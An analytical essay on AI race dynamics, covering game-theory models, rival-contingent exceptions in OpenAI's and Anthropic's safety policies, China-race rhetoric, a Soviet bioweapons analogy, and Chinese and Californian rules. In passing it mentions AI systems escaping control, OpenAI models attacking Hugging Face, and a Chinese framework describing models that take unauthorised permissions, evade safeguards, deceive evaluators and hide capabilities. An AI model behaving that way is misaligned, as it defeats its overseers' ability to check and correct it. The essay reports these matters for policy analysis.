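Shortcuts can spread even when no team misjudges its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

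A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.8 that has cut its safety level to 0.4 and scores 0.4. Cutting safety gains little when μ is high, because differences in skill are usually large, but it is almost the only way to win when μ is close to 0.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

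s = μ / (en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More enmity or more teams means less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
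| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay in front. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. And if skill matters enough, adding teams that know only their own capability lowers the risk, because a weak team that gambles is then less likely to win.

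Enmity also helps distinguish worry about a rival's carelessness from worry about its power, which people often confuse. At e = 1, a team wants to beat its rival just as badly however careful the rival is, because it considers a safe AI in the rival's hands no better than a disaster. Taken literally, the shortcut argument assumes e = 0, where a state would be content to lose to an equally safe rival. An official who would be just as alarmed if a careful rival won, whether China or the United States, is acting on worry about power rather than on the rival's supposed carelessness.

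### How much a shortcut helps

In that race the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They consider two states, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety, and give state i this chance of winning against state j:

P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

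They call m decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows, a side with even a tiny lead becomes certain to win.

Whether a rival's carelessness can justify a shortcut depends largely on decisiveness (m). Suppose two equally capable states each have a 10% risk, and one raises its risk to 20%. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if m is 1, to 62% if m is 5 and to 73% if m is 10. By the threshold formula, the rival's risk would have to exceed 220% (which is impossible), 61% and 42% respectively to justify the shortcut. A state therefore has almost no excuse for a shortcut while nobody knows which research will succeed, but a better one when the remaining steps are clear.

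Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the British and American governments were much surer that a bomb was possible, and their priority shifted from safety to speed. The Americans went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable.

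Fear of Germany helped to justify such risks. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who noted that the bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, when fear of Germany no longer justified them.

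A government can also be wrong about who is ahead. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. This mistake was about capability, not safety, but overestimating a rival's carelessness could lead to a similar overreaction.

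Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect of states revealing their capabilities depends on decisiveness (m). Openness lowers the risk when m is low, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but it can raise the risk when m is high, because states that learn they are close cut safety steeply. In their main example, the switch comes at about m = 6. Nobody knows the value of m for AI, so it is hard to advise states on whether to reveal their capabilities.

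They come closest to the presumption that rivals cut corners when they compare types of government. By analogy with research on military casualties, they suppose that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. This shows how a state that dislikes risk could become careless because it presumes its rival is, but it can't show that autocracies are careless, because the model assumes it.

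### Kydd's model of trust

In the race models, each side works out how the other will behave from its incentives, and gets it right. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, studied states that doubt each other's motives and may be wrong. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give payoffs for a simple version of his model. Applied to safety, a state that prefers mutual restraint would value the outcomes like this:

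| | Rival keeps its safety measures | Rival takes shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps its safety measures | 2 | −1 |
| State takes shortcuts | 1 | 0 |

An untrustworthy state, by contrast, values being the only one to take shortcuts at 2 and mutual restraint at only 1, so it takes shortcuts whatever the other side does.

The state's trust, t, is the probability it gives to the rival preferring mutual restraint. If a trustworthy rival would keep its safety measures, the state can expect a payoff of 2t − (1 − t) from keeping its own and t from taking shortcuts. Restraint is better only if t is above one half. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint but trust each other only 40% will both take shortcuts and get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each.

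Presuming that a rival cuts corners can create a security dilemma, in which states that mean no harm make each other less secure by trying to protect themselves. A government that fears a careless rival tells its developers to hurry. The rival sees only that models are coming out sooner, takes this as a sign of carelessness, and hurries too, which seems to confirm the first government's fear. By then both sides are cutting corners, even if neither was at first.

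Kydd thought tragedies of this kind were less common than conflicts in which at least one side is untrustworthy, and he put the early Cold War in the second group. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he argued that trustworthy states can still reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. They start with a limited act of restraint and attempt something larger if the other side does the same.

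The first step has to be small enough for a trustworthy state to risk and large enough that an untrustworthy state won't find it worth faking. Let α be the stakes in the first round as a fraction of those in the second. With the payoffs above and trust t below one half, the first condition holds if α is below 2t/(1 − 2t), and the second if α is above 2t. If trust is one third, any α between about 0.67 and 2 will work, but if trust is 10%, α has to be between 0.20 and 0.25. As Kydd said, there is always a step of the right size, but two deeply distrustful governments would have to guess it almost exactly.

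People do worse than this in experiments. Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for up to a dollar in the second round. Medium-sized first steps worked best, as the theory predicts. But when trust started at one third, pairs of trustworthy players still fell into conflict 60–80% of the time, even with first steps of that size. Results from students playing for a dollar may not carry over to ministers, but the participants knew the exact odds that their partner was trustworthy, and governments don't.

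*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies a similar idea to two AI firms that can keep developing or stop for good. It opens with statements from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused. In the model, the risk of disaster depends only on how far the leading firm has gone, so a firm that expects its rival never to stop gains little safety by stopping and gives up profit. When both firms start with too little trust in each other, disaster is certain in every equilibrium.

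That is an argument that restraint is futile, and it can persuade a firm that doesn't think its own victory would be any safer. Faster monitoring doesn't always help. If each firm can quickly see when the other has stopped, each may wait for the other to go first. At middling levels of trust, this can destroy an agreement that still faster monitoring would restore. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that firms have more reason to break a slowdown when their internal models stay hidden for longer, because they can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

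### What the models leave out

In the shortcut argument and the basic race models, one side wins and its victory keeps the loser's system out of use. But American and Chinese models are already in use side by side. Suppose both states deploy, and either system could independently cause the disaster, with probability a for the state considering a shortcut and r for its rival. The total risk is then 1 − (1 − a)(1 − r). If a is 10% and r is 40%, the total is 46%. A shortcut that raises a to 15% raises the total to 49%. Unless the shortcut stops the rival from deploying or makes the rival more careful, it adds danger however careless the rival is.

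Emery-Xu and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the loser's safety count as well as the winner's. The more the loser's safety counts, the less each state invests in safety, because it gets less of the benefit.

The prize may also be shared. In the model from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the benefits according to their speed, and two safe developers who finish together split them. Second place is then worth having, so there is less reason to gamble for first. It also matters who suffers from an accident. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the developer that ignored safety. If that were true in reality, a careless rival would be likely to ruin itself, and a careful state could wait. The harm from a faulty product that drove away customers might fall only on its developer, but the harm from an AI system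 that escaped control would not.

The third premise is that safety work slows a developer down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states flatly that building human-level AI without regard for safety is faster and easier. That is plausible for a month of testing for biological weapons, which does not improve the product. It is less plausible for training that makes a model follow instructions, or for security that stops a customer's agent from obeying a stranger. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a reader of Armstrong and colleagues objected that teams would need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. Where the reader is right, the premise is false, because skipping safety work lowers a developer's chance of winning.

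States can also bargain, which the one-shot models don't allow. *The IAEA Solution* describes pacts in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Some of these pacts hold without an outside enforcer, because both sides do better by keeping them.

Finally, some states value winning for its own sake. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention prestige, and the space race is an example. Suppose a state knows its rival is careful, with a risk of 10%. Skipping the outside review would raise the total risk of disaster by 3.25 percentage points and the state's chance of winning by 15 points. The state will skip the review if it values victory itself more than about 22% as much as avoiding a disaster.

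## Who has cited a rival's conduct as a reason to relax safety?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats a rival's carelessness as a possible reason for OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards. The framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High level when it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and the Critical level when it creates new kinds of risk. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

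A short section on "marginal risk" contains the exception. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own required safeguards in the same area. A rival's carelessness about cyberattacks would therefore not allow OpenAI to relax its protection against biological weapons. OpenAI first has to "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support its claim that they are.

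OpenAI's argument, which is different from the one about winning a race, is that its safeguards achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. For example, if anyone can download a model that explains how to make a known biological weapon, a terrorist who can't get the explanation from OpenAI's model will use that one instead.

The reasoning is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If a rival's system has escaped control, that doesn't make it any safer for OpenAI's system to escape too. The framework separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model elsewhere, but not in the marginal-risk clause.

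### The condition about overall risk

The promise not to "meaningfully increase" the overall risk is easiest to keep when the rival is most dangerous. If either of two systems could independently cause a disaster, a company that raises its own risk from a to a′ raises the total by

(1 − r)(a′ − a)

where r is the rival's risk. Suppose a company weakens its safeguards and its own risk rises from 5% to 10% (again, these numbers are invented). Against a rival with a 20% risk, this adds four percentage points to the total. Against a rival with a 90% risk, it adds only half a point, because a disaster was likely anyway.

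Several companies can also reason this way at once. Suppose one careless developer has a 50% risk and four careful ones have a 5% risk each, for a total of about 59%. If one careful developer doubles its risk to 10%, the total rises to about 61%, and that developer may call the increase small. If all four double their risk, the total rises to about 67%. OpenAI's clause doesn't require it to consider whether other companies are about to make the same adjustment.

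The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival prevents some races to the bottom. If two companies both followed it, neither could use the clause to become less protective than the other. But both could lower their safeguards to just above the level of a third company that followed no such rule. If that company had no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet the condition.

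The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. It would be reasonable to expect such a requirement, since the rival's conduct was the reason for lowering them.

### Who judges the rival

OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival has been careless. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. The advisory group may ask outside experts for their opinion, but the clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree.

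The framework doesn't explain what would count as rigorous confirmation. Confirmation might be feasible for an open-weight model, because OpenAI could test how dangerous the model was and how easily its refusals could be removed. It would be close to impossible, without inspections or spying, if a rival kept the model inside its laboratory. OpenAI mentioned only a developer that "releases" a high-risk system when it announced the clause, but the framework also covers a developer that builds one without releasing it.

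Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less conspicuously. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds, along with "any public evidence" of those models' safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say here that it must rigorously confirm anything or announce that a rival's conduct affected the decision. It does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise it.

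If a careful Chinese developer published nothing, OpenAI might overestimate the existing risk and underestimate the value of its own safeguards. A Chinese company relying on American system cards could make the opposite mistake if the safeguards worked less well in practice than the cards described.

At least for biological weapons, a rival's release can't change whether OpenAI's model counts as High, because OpenAI measures how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. If dangerous models became common, OpenAI could argue only that its own model needed fewer safeguards, not that it was harmless.

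DeepSeek does lighter testing on models that are weaker than the best open-weight model. This rule compares models' capabilities, so DeepSeek doesn't have to decide whether other developers were careless. But it shares OpenAI's assumption that a release does less harm when something comparable is already public, and it has the same weakness if each new model makes the next one seem to add little risk.

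### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. In August 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised only to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and didn't mention the clause about rivals. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a revised framework by early December, so the clause is probably still in effect.

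OpenAI doesn't seem to have used it either. Using it would require a public acknowledgement, and the changes OpenAI announced in August made its safeguards stricter. It paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold and required stronger isolation for systems that execute code written by models. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to its more capable models.

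These measures took substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it was watching. A developer that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for something else. But OpenAI attributed the changes to its own incident and to the abilities of its upcoming model, Astra, and didn't claim to know whether its rivals were devoting similar resources to such measures.

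This is good evidence that OpenAI was not using rivals as an excuse to weaken these safeguards. An outsider learns less from it about whether rivals influenced other decisions through the baseline review, which need not leave a separate public record.

The law may also limit how far OpenAI could relax. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company meets its duties under a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers some smaller disasters than the older framework, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI may not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and the framework's rules for accepting risk make no exception for a careless rival.

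OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it may consider other deployed models in its analysis. But a company that weakened its safeguards under the marginal-risk clause would also have to show that it met its legal duties. The clause would be most useful where OpenAI's own policy is stricter than the law.

### Anthropic's lead over its competitors

Anthropic has allowed for exceptions since its first Responsible Scaling Policy, but the conditions for them have become less demanding. The first version, from September 2023, envisaged a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic would have consulted governments before acting.

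By October 2024, another developer's ordinary commercial model could have been enough for Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it might do so if someone else passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned, as OpenAI did six months later, that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation.

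The policy still contained a well-known promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic had matched levels of capability with the safety and security measures each would require. If Anthropic couldn't put the measures for the next level in place before a model reached it, the company would pause development and deployment.

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported at the time. The policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in the version that took effect in July.

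A condition about Anthropic's lead is different from one about a rival's safety practice. A competitor could test its models thoroughly, contain them well and still be close behind. Anthropic would then lose its reason to pause, just as it would if the competitor were careless. The condition makes sense if Anthropic assumes that competitors are less careful than it is, but it can apply the condition without checking that assumption.

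A lead is easier to observe than safety practice, since companies release models and outsiders compare them on benchmarks. It is still uncertain, because a rival may have a stronger model that it hasn't released, and Anthropic may lead in programming but not in biology. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead, and it would be under the most pressure to continue when the race was closest.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic paused while level with less careful companies, they would move ahead, and its pause might do little to reduce the danger. But suppose three companies are about equally advanced and all would prefer to pause. If all three followed the same rule, each would carry on because none has a significant lead. The rule permits a company that is well ahead to pause, but a pause would also be valuable when several companies are approaching a dangerous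 capability together.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by one of the people responsible for the new policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. Many people still thought the company had promised to pause even if others didn't, and the author accepts that Anthropic was to blame for this impression. Part of the 2026 change was therefore to state openly what the earlier exceptions had already allowed. Outsiders who treated the old promise as binding overestimated how much it revealed about what Anthropic would do under pressure.

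Later that year, Anthropic did delay the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, the company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to give up some time, but not whether it thought it had a significant lead. It may also have judged that six weeks was too short to set it back much.

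Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. It argued that some safety measures benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't require itself to confirm a rival's conduct before relaxing its safety measures, or to stay more protective than the rival. It therefore has more freedom to relax them, and outsiders would have less to check if it did.

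### Using the same worry to ask for common rules

Doubt about rivals can also lead a company to ask for rules that bind everyone. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. They cited the company's pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which they said had hurt it competitively. They wrote that OpenAI had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards.

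If OpenAI doesn't know how its competitors' standards compare with its own, as it admits, it can hardly have rigorously confirmed that one of them is careless. The marginal-risk clause's first condition for lowering safeguards would therefore be difficult to meet for most rivals, though perhaps not for one that had released an unprotected open-weight model.

As InfoCom describes the proposal, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed an agreed level of capability. Companies that took more precautions would then no longer be at a disadvantage. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

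Perplexity scores would be hard to use to judge a rival. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that they are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders couldn't verify them because they came from internal code. American officials would have the same problem with a similar chart from a Chinese laboratory. Even a reliable measure of capability would only establish when a developer needed safeguards, and someone would still have to check whether the developer had them.

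OpenAI also has a commercial interest in common rules, because they would impose on its competitors costs that it already pays. That is a reason to read the details carefully, but it doesn't make the pause less real. A company that only wanted to exploit fear of careless rivals could have used the marginal-risk clause instead of pausing.

### Politicians and investors

Politicians and investors cite China without the conditions that companies attach to their policies. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk of AI was that China, rather than the West, would achieve global dominance. He proposed developing AI as fast as possible and leaving companies free to do so. His firm invests in AI companies, so he would profit from this policy, though he may also have believed what he wrote about China.

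Vice-president JD Vance gave a similar reason in an interview with *The New York Times* in May 2025. Asked whether the government might need to pause AI development, he wondered whether China would pause too, and worried that Americans might come to depend on AI controlled by Beijing. The Trump administration was still using a form of this argument in autumn 2026, refusing to slow down because China wouldn't.

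None of these arguments depends on China being careless. Like the teams with high enmity in the race models, Andreessen and Vance mainly fear that the rival will win. Better information about Chinese safety practice probably wouldn't change their minds. Reliable evidence that China had stopped might answer Vance's question, though.

Companies also cite rivals when arguing against rules that aren't about safety. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that American companies could lose the AI race if they couldn't train models on copyrighted material while Chinese developers could. Changing copyright law wouldn't have required OpenAI to skip any safety test. Any list of companies that cite China to escape regulation should keep such cases separate from shortcuts in safety work.

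Chinese executives have made the same kind of argument. In 2023 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, said that failing to develop AI would be the greatest insecurity. He was worried about China falling behind, and his reasoning would hold whether or not American laboratories were careful. His company sells AI products, so he has much the same commercial interest as Andreessen.

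In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI as a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it might encourage developers to neglect safety and might make cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether China was racing the United States to superintelligence.

Criticism of race rhetoric is strongest where a speaker cites the race as a settled fact. It is harder to show that the rhetoric caused a particular shortcut. A company may decide to release a model early for other reasons and cite China afterwards because the argument is popular. To tell whether the rhetoric influenced the decision, an outsider would need internal records from before it was made. Such records rarely become public, but similar ones exist for an older weapons programme.

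### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stockpile and turned part of Fort Detrick, the centre of its programme, over to cancer research. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. The convention did not provide for routine inspections.

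The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that it had continued in breach of the convention.

Many people who worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, who had been deputy head of Biopreparat before he moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon when he said the United States was ending its own programme. They knew the Americans had ordered the destruction of their weapons and dismissed many scientists, but they took this to mean that the American programme had become more secret.

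This is another example of the inherent bad faith model. Destroying a stockpile and closing laboratories means giving up military capability, so it should have made Soviet scientists at least somewhat less suspicious. But they had no way to inspect American laboratories, and they knew from their own work that a state could hide a weapons programme behind civilian research.

American intelligence may have made Soviet suspicion worse. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to feed the Soviets false information about a continuing secret biological programme. David Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000) describes a related operation in which an American sergeant pretended to spy for the Soviets and passed them misleading documents about nerve gas, partly to tempt them into wasting money on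 research that would fail.

If Garthoff is right, one part of the American government was undermining the message that another part had sent by closing its laboratories. Soviet officials would have had actual reports of American cheating, so their belief would not have been pure prejudice. However, nobody has shown that Soviet leaders made any decision because of these reports. They would have had other intelligence too, and they may have approved the expansion for other reasons.

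The Soviet Union had several reasons to pursue biological weapons. It had worked on them since the 1920s, so it did not need an American example to begin. Generals wanted the weapons for a major war. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, urged the leadership to build weapons using new discoveries in genetics. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after decades of political interference, and a military programme was a way to get money for it, so a scientist in his position could sincerely fear the Americans and also benefit from that fear.

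The Soviet attitude to inspections is some evidence that belief in American cheating wasn't the main motive. A government that was keeping the rules and feared its rival wasn't would have good reason to want inspectors at Fort Detrick. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its own territory, and once it was breaking the convention, it had more to lose from them than the United States did. Its leaders may still have thought the Americans were cheating, since a cheating state will avoid inspections whatever it believes about its rival.

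A better test came in December 1991, when Alibek visited American sites with a Soviet delegation. He saw disused buildings and peaceful laboratory work, and concluded that the United States had no offensive programme. Because the visit changed his mind, his earlier belief had probably been sincere. By his account, military officials at home still wanted the delegation to report evidence of American weapons.

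## What do published commitments, rules and test reports show?

Alibek could tour the American sites he had suspected. Governments that want to judge each other's AI developers can't do that, so they mostly read documents. A company can sign a pledge in an afternoon, but publishing test results for a named model takes weeks of work and may embarrass the company.

### Pledges

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The American signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and the only Chinese signatory was Zhipu, the Beijing developer now known as Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level.

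Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published the safety framework it promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks in 2024. Meta and xAI had published theirs by the Paris summit, though xAI's was only a draft. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai still had none in summer 2026. The institute also told Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full framework.

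The American companies have a worse record on promises to pause. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approached a dangerous limit, some by adding conditions about competitors. All four had published the kind of document that Z.ai promised but never released, then softened the part that would have required the greatest sacrifice.

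In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find faults, protect data, and be open about what their models could and couldn't do. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, but the Chinese commitments don't require companies to name an intolerable level of risk or to stop if they reach it.

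Outsiders can check very little of this. People abroad won't know whether a safety team has 50 members or two. DeepSeek has arguably kept its promise to be open by publishing a general account of how it trains and tests its models. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that in this account the company also says it is developing internal risk-management systems and admits that its models can produce false information, which it can't fully prevent. However, such a description doesn't include test results for any particular model.

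Signing a pledge is weak evidence of care because careless companies can sign too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 in 100 careful developers would sign and 90 in 100 careless ones would. Signing would then raise the odds that a developer is careful by only about 6% (a likelihood ratio of 95/90). Refusing would be stronger evidence because it would halve those odds (a ratio of 5/10), but few of the leading companies in either country have refused.

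### Frameworks

A framework can commit a developer to much more than a pledge does, because it can specify which tests to run and what to do about the results. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, Brian Tse's consultancy, published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025. It asks developers to set "red lines" that a model must never cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A model below the yellow lines can go into routine use. A model between the yellow and red lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

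The Shanghai laboratory's framework is close in design to American ones. The laboratory has used it to assess about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the findings were similar to those of Western laboratories. But the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at either company, or at Z.ai, almost a year after the Shanghai one appeared.

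Lack of expertise is a less plausible innocent explanation for why a Chinese company hasn't published a framework now that a laboratory in Shanghai has published one that it could copy. The company may still lack the people and computing power to carry out a framework, think its own models are too weak to need one, or have one that it hasn't made public.

The government's version is broader and less demanding. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has issued a framework each September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the second version already covered loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, warning in its preface that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether the speed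 and direction of this exceed their ability to foresee and control it. It also describes models that acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive their evaluators and hide their capabilities.

But Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, notes that the framework sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models. A developer in Hangzhou could agree with the whole passage on models that deceive their evaluators and still release a model without testing it for such deception.

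Guidance for model developers takes up about two of the 48 pages in the Chinese text of TC260's framework, and the appendix on managing the risks of AI agents takes up about nine. The framework's first principle gives equal weight to development and safety, then calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and the goal. Critics in Washington and diplomats from Beijing could therefore quote different parts of it to support opposite views of China's priorities.

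The yearly revisions to China's AI Safety Governance Framework may not reflect growing alarm. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the second version, argues that the Cyberspace Administration uses the updates to keep its influence over AI policy. If so, a new edition would appear every autumn whether or not officials had become more worried. The material they add each year is better evidence of their views than the fact that they publish.

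### Binding rules

China has rules that companies must obey. To offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company must test it, submit the results to the authorities and get onto a government list. The list has more than 6,000 approved companies, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that in 2023 companies delayed model releases for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. Those approvals were essentially licences, but he says the process has since become more like registration.

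The tests follow a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of a technical document issued by TC260 in February 2024. That document lists 31 risks, most of them concerning what a model might write, such as subversion of the state, discrimination, defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

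These are concrete requirements with pass marks, which many Western frameworks lack. But they don't address cyberattacks or escape from control, so a model could pass all of them and still be very good at breaking into a power company's network.

A place on the list doesn't prove that a company took the tests seriously, because online vendors promise to guide companies through the paperwork for a fee. The register also covers services offered to the Chinese public, and a company can keep changing the model behind a registered chatbot. Developers must report some changes, but the list doesn't include test results for each version, so outsiders can't tell whether the model people use today is the one the company tested. A company that only publishes a model's weights for download, without running a service for the Chinese public, doesn't need to register it. That leaves out much of what foreigners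 worry about, since they are more likely to download a Chinese model than to use a registered Chinese app.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or what counts as passing.

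A Chinese regulator sees test results that the public doesn't, while in California the public can read a company's own account of tests that the state didn't choose. A foreign analyst who has only public documents will therefore learn more about a company under California's rules than about one under China's, even if both do the same amount of safety work.

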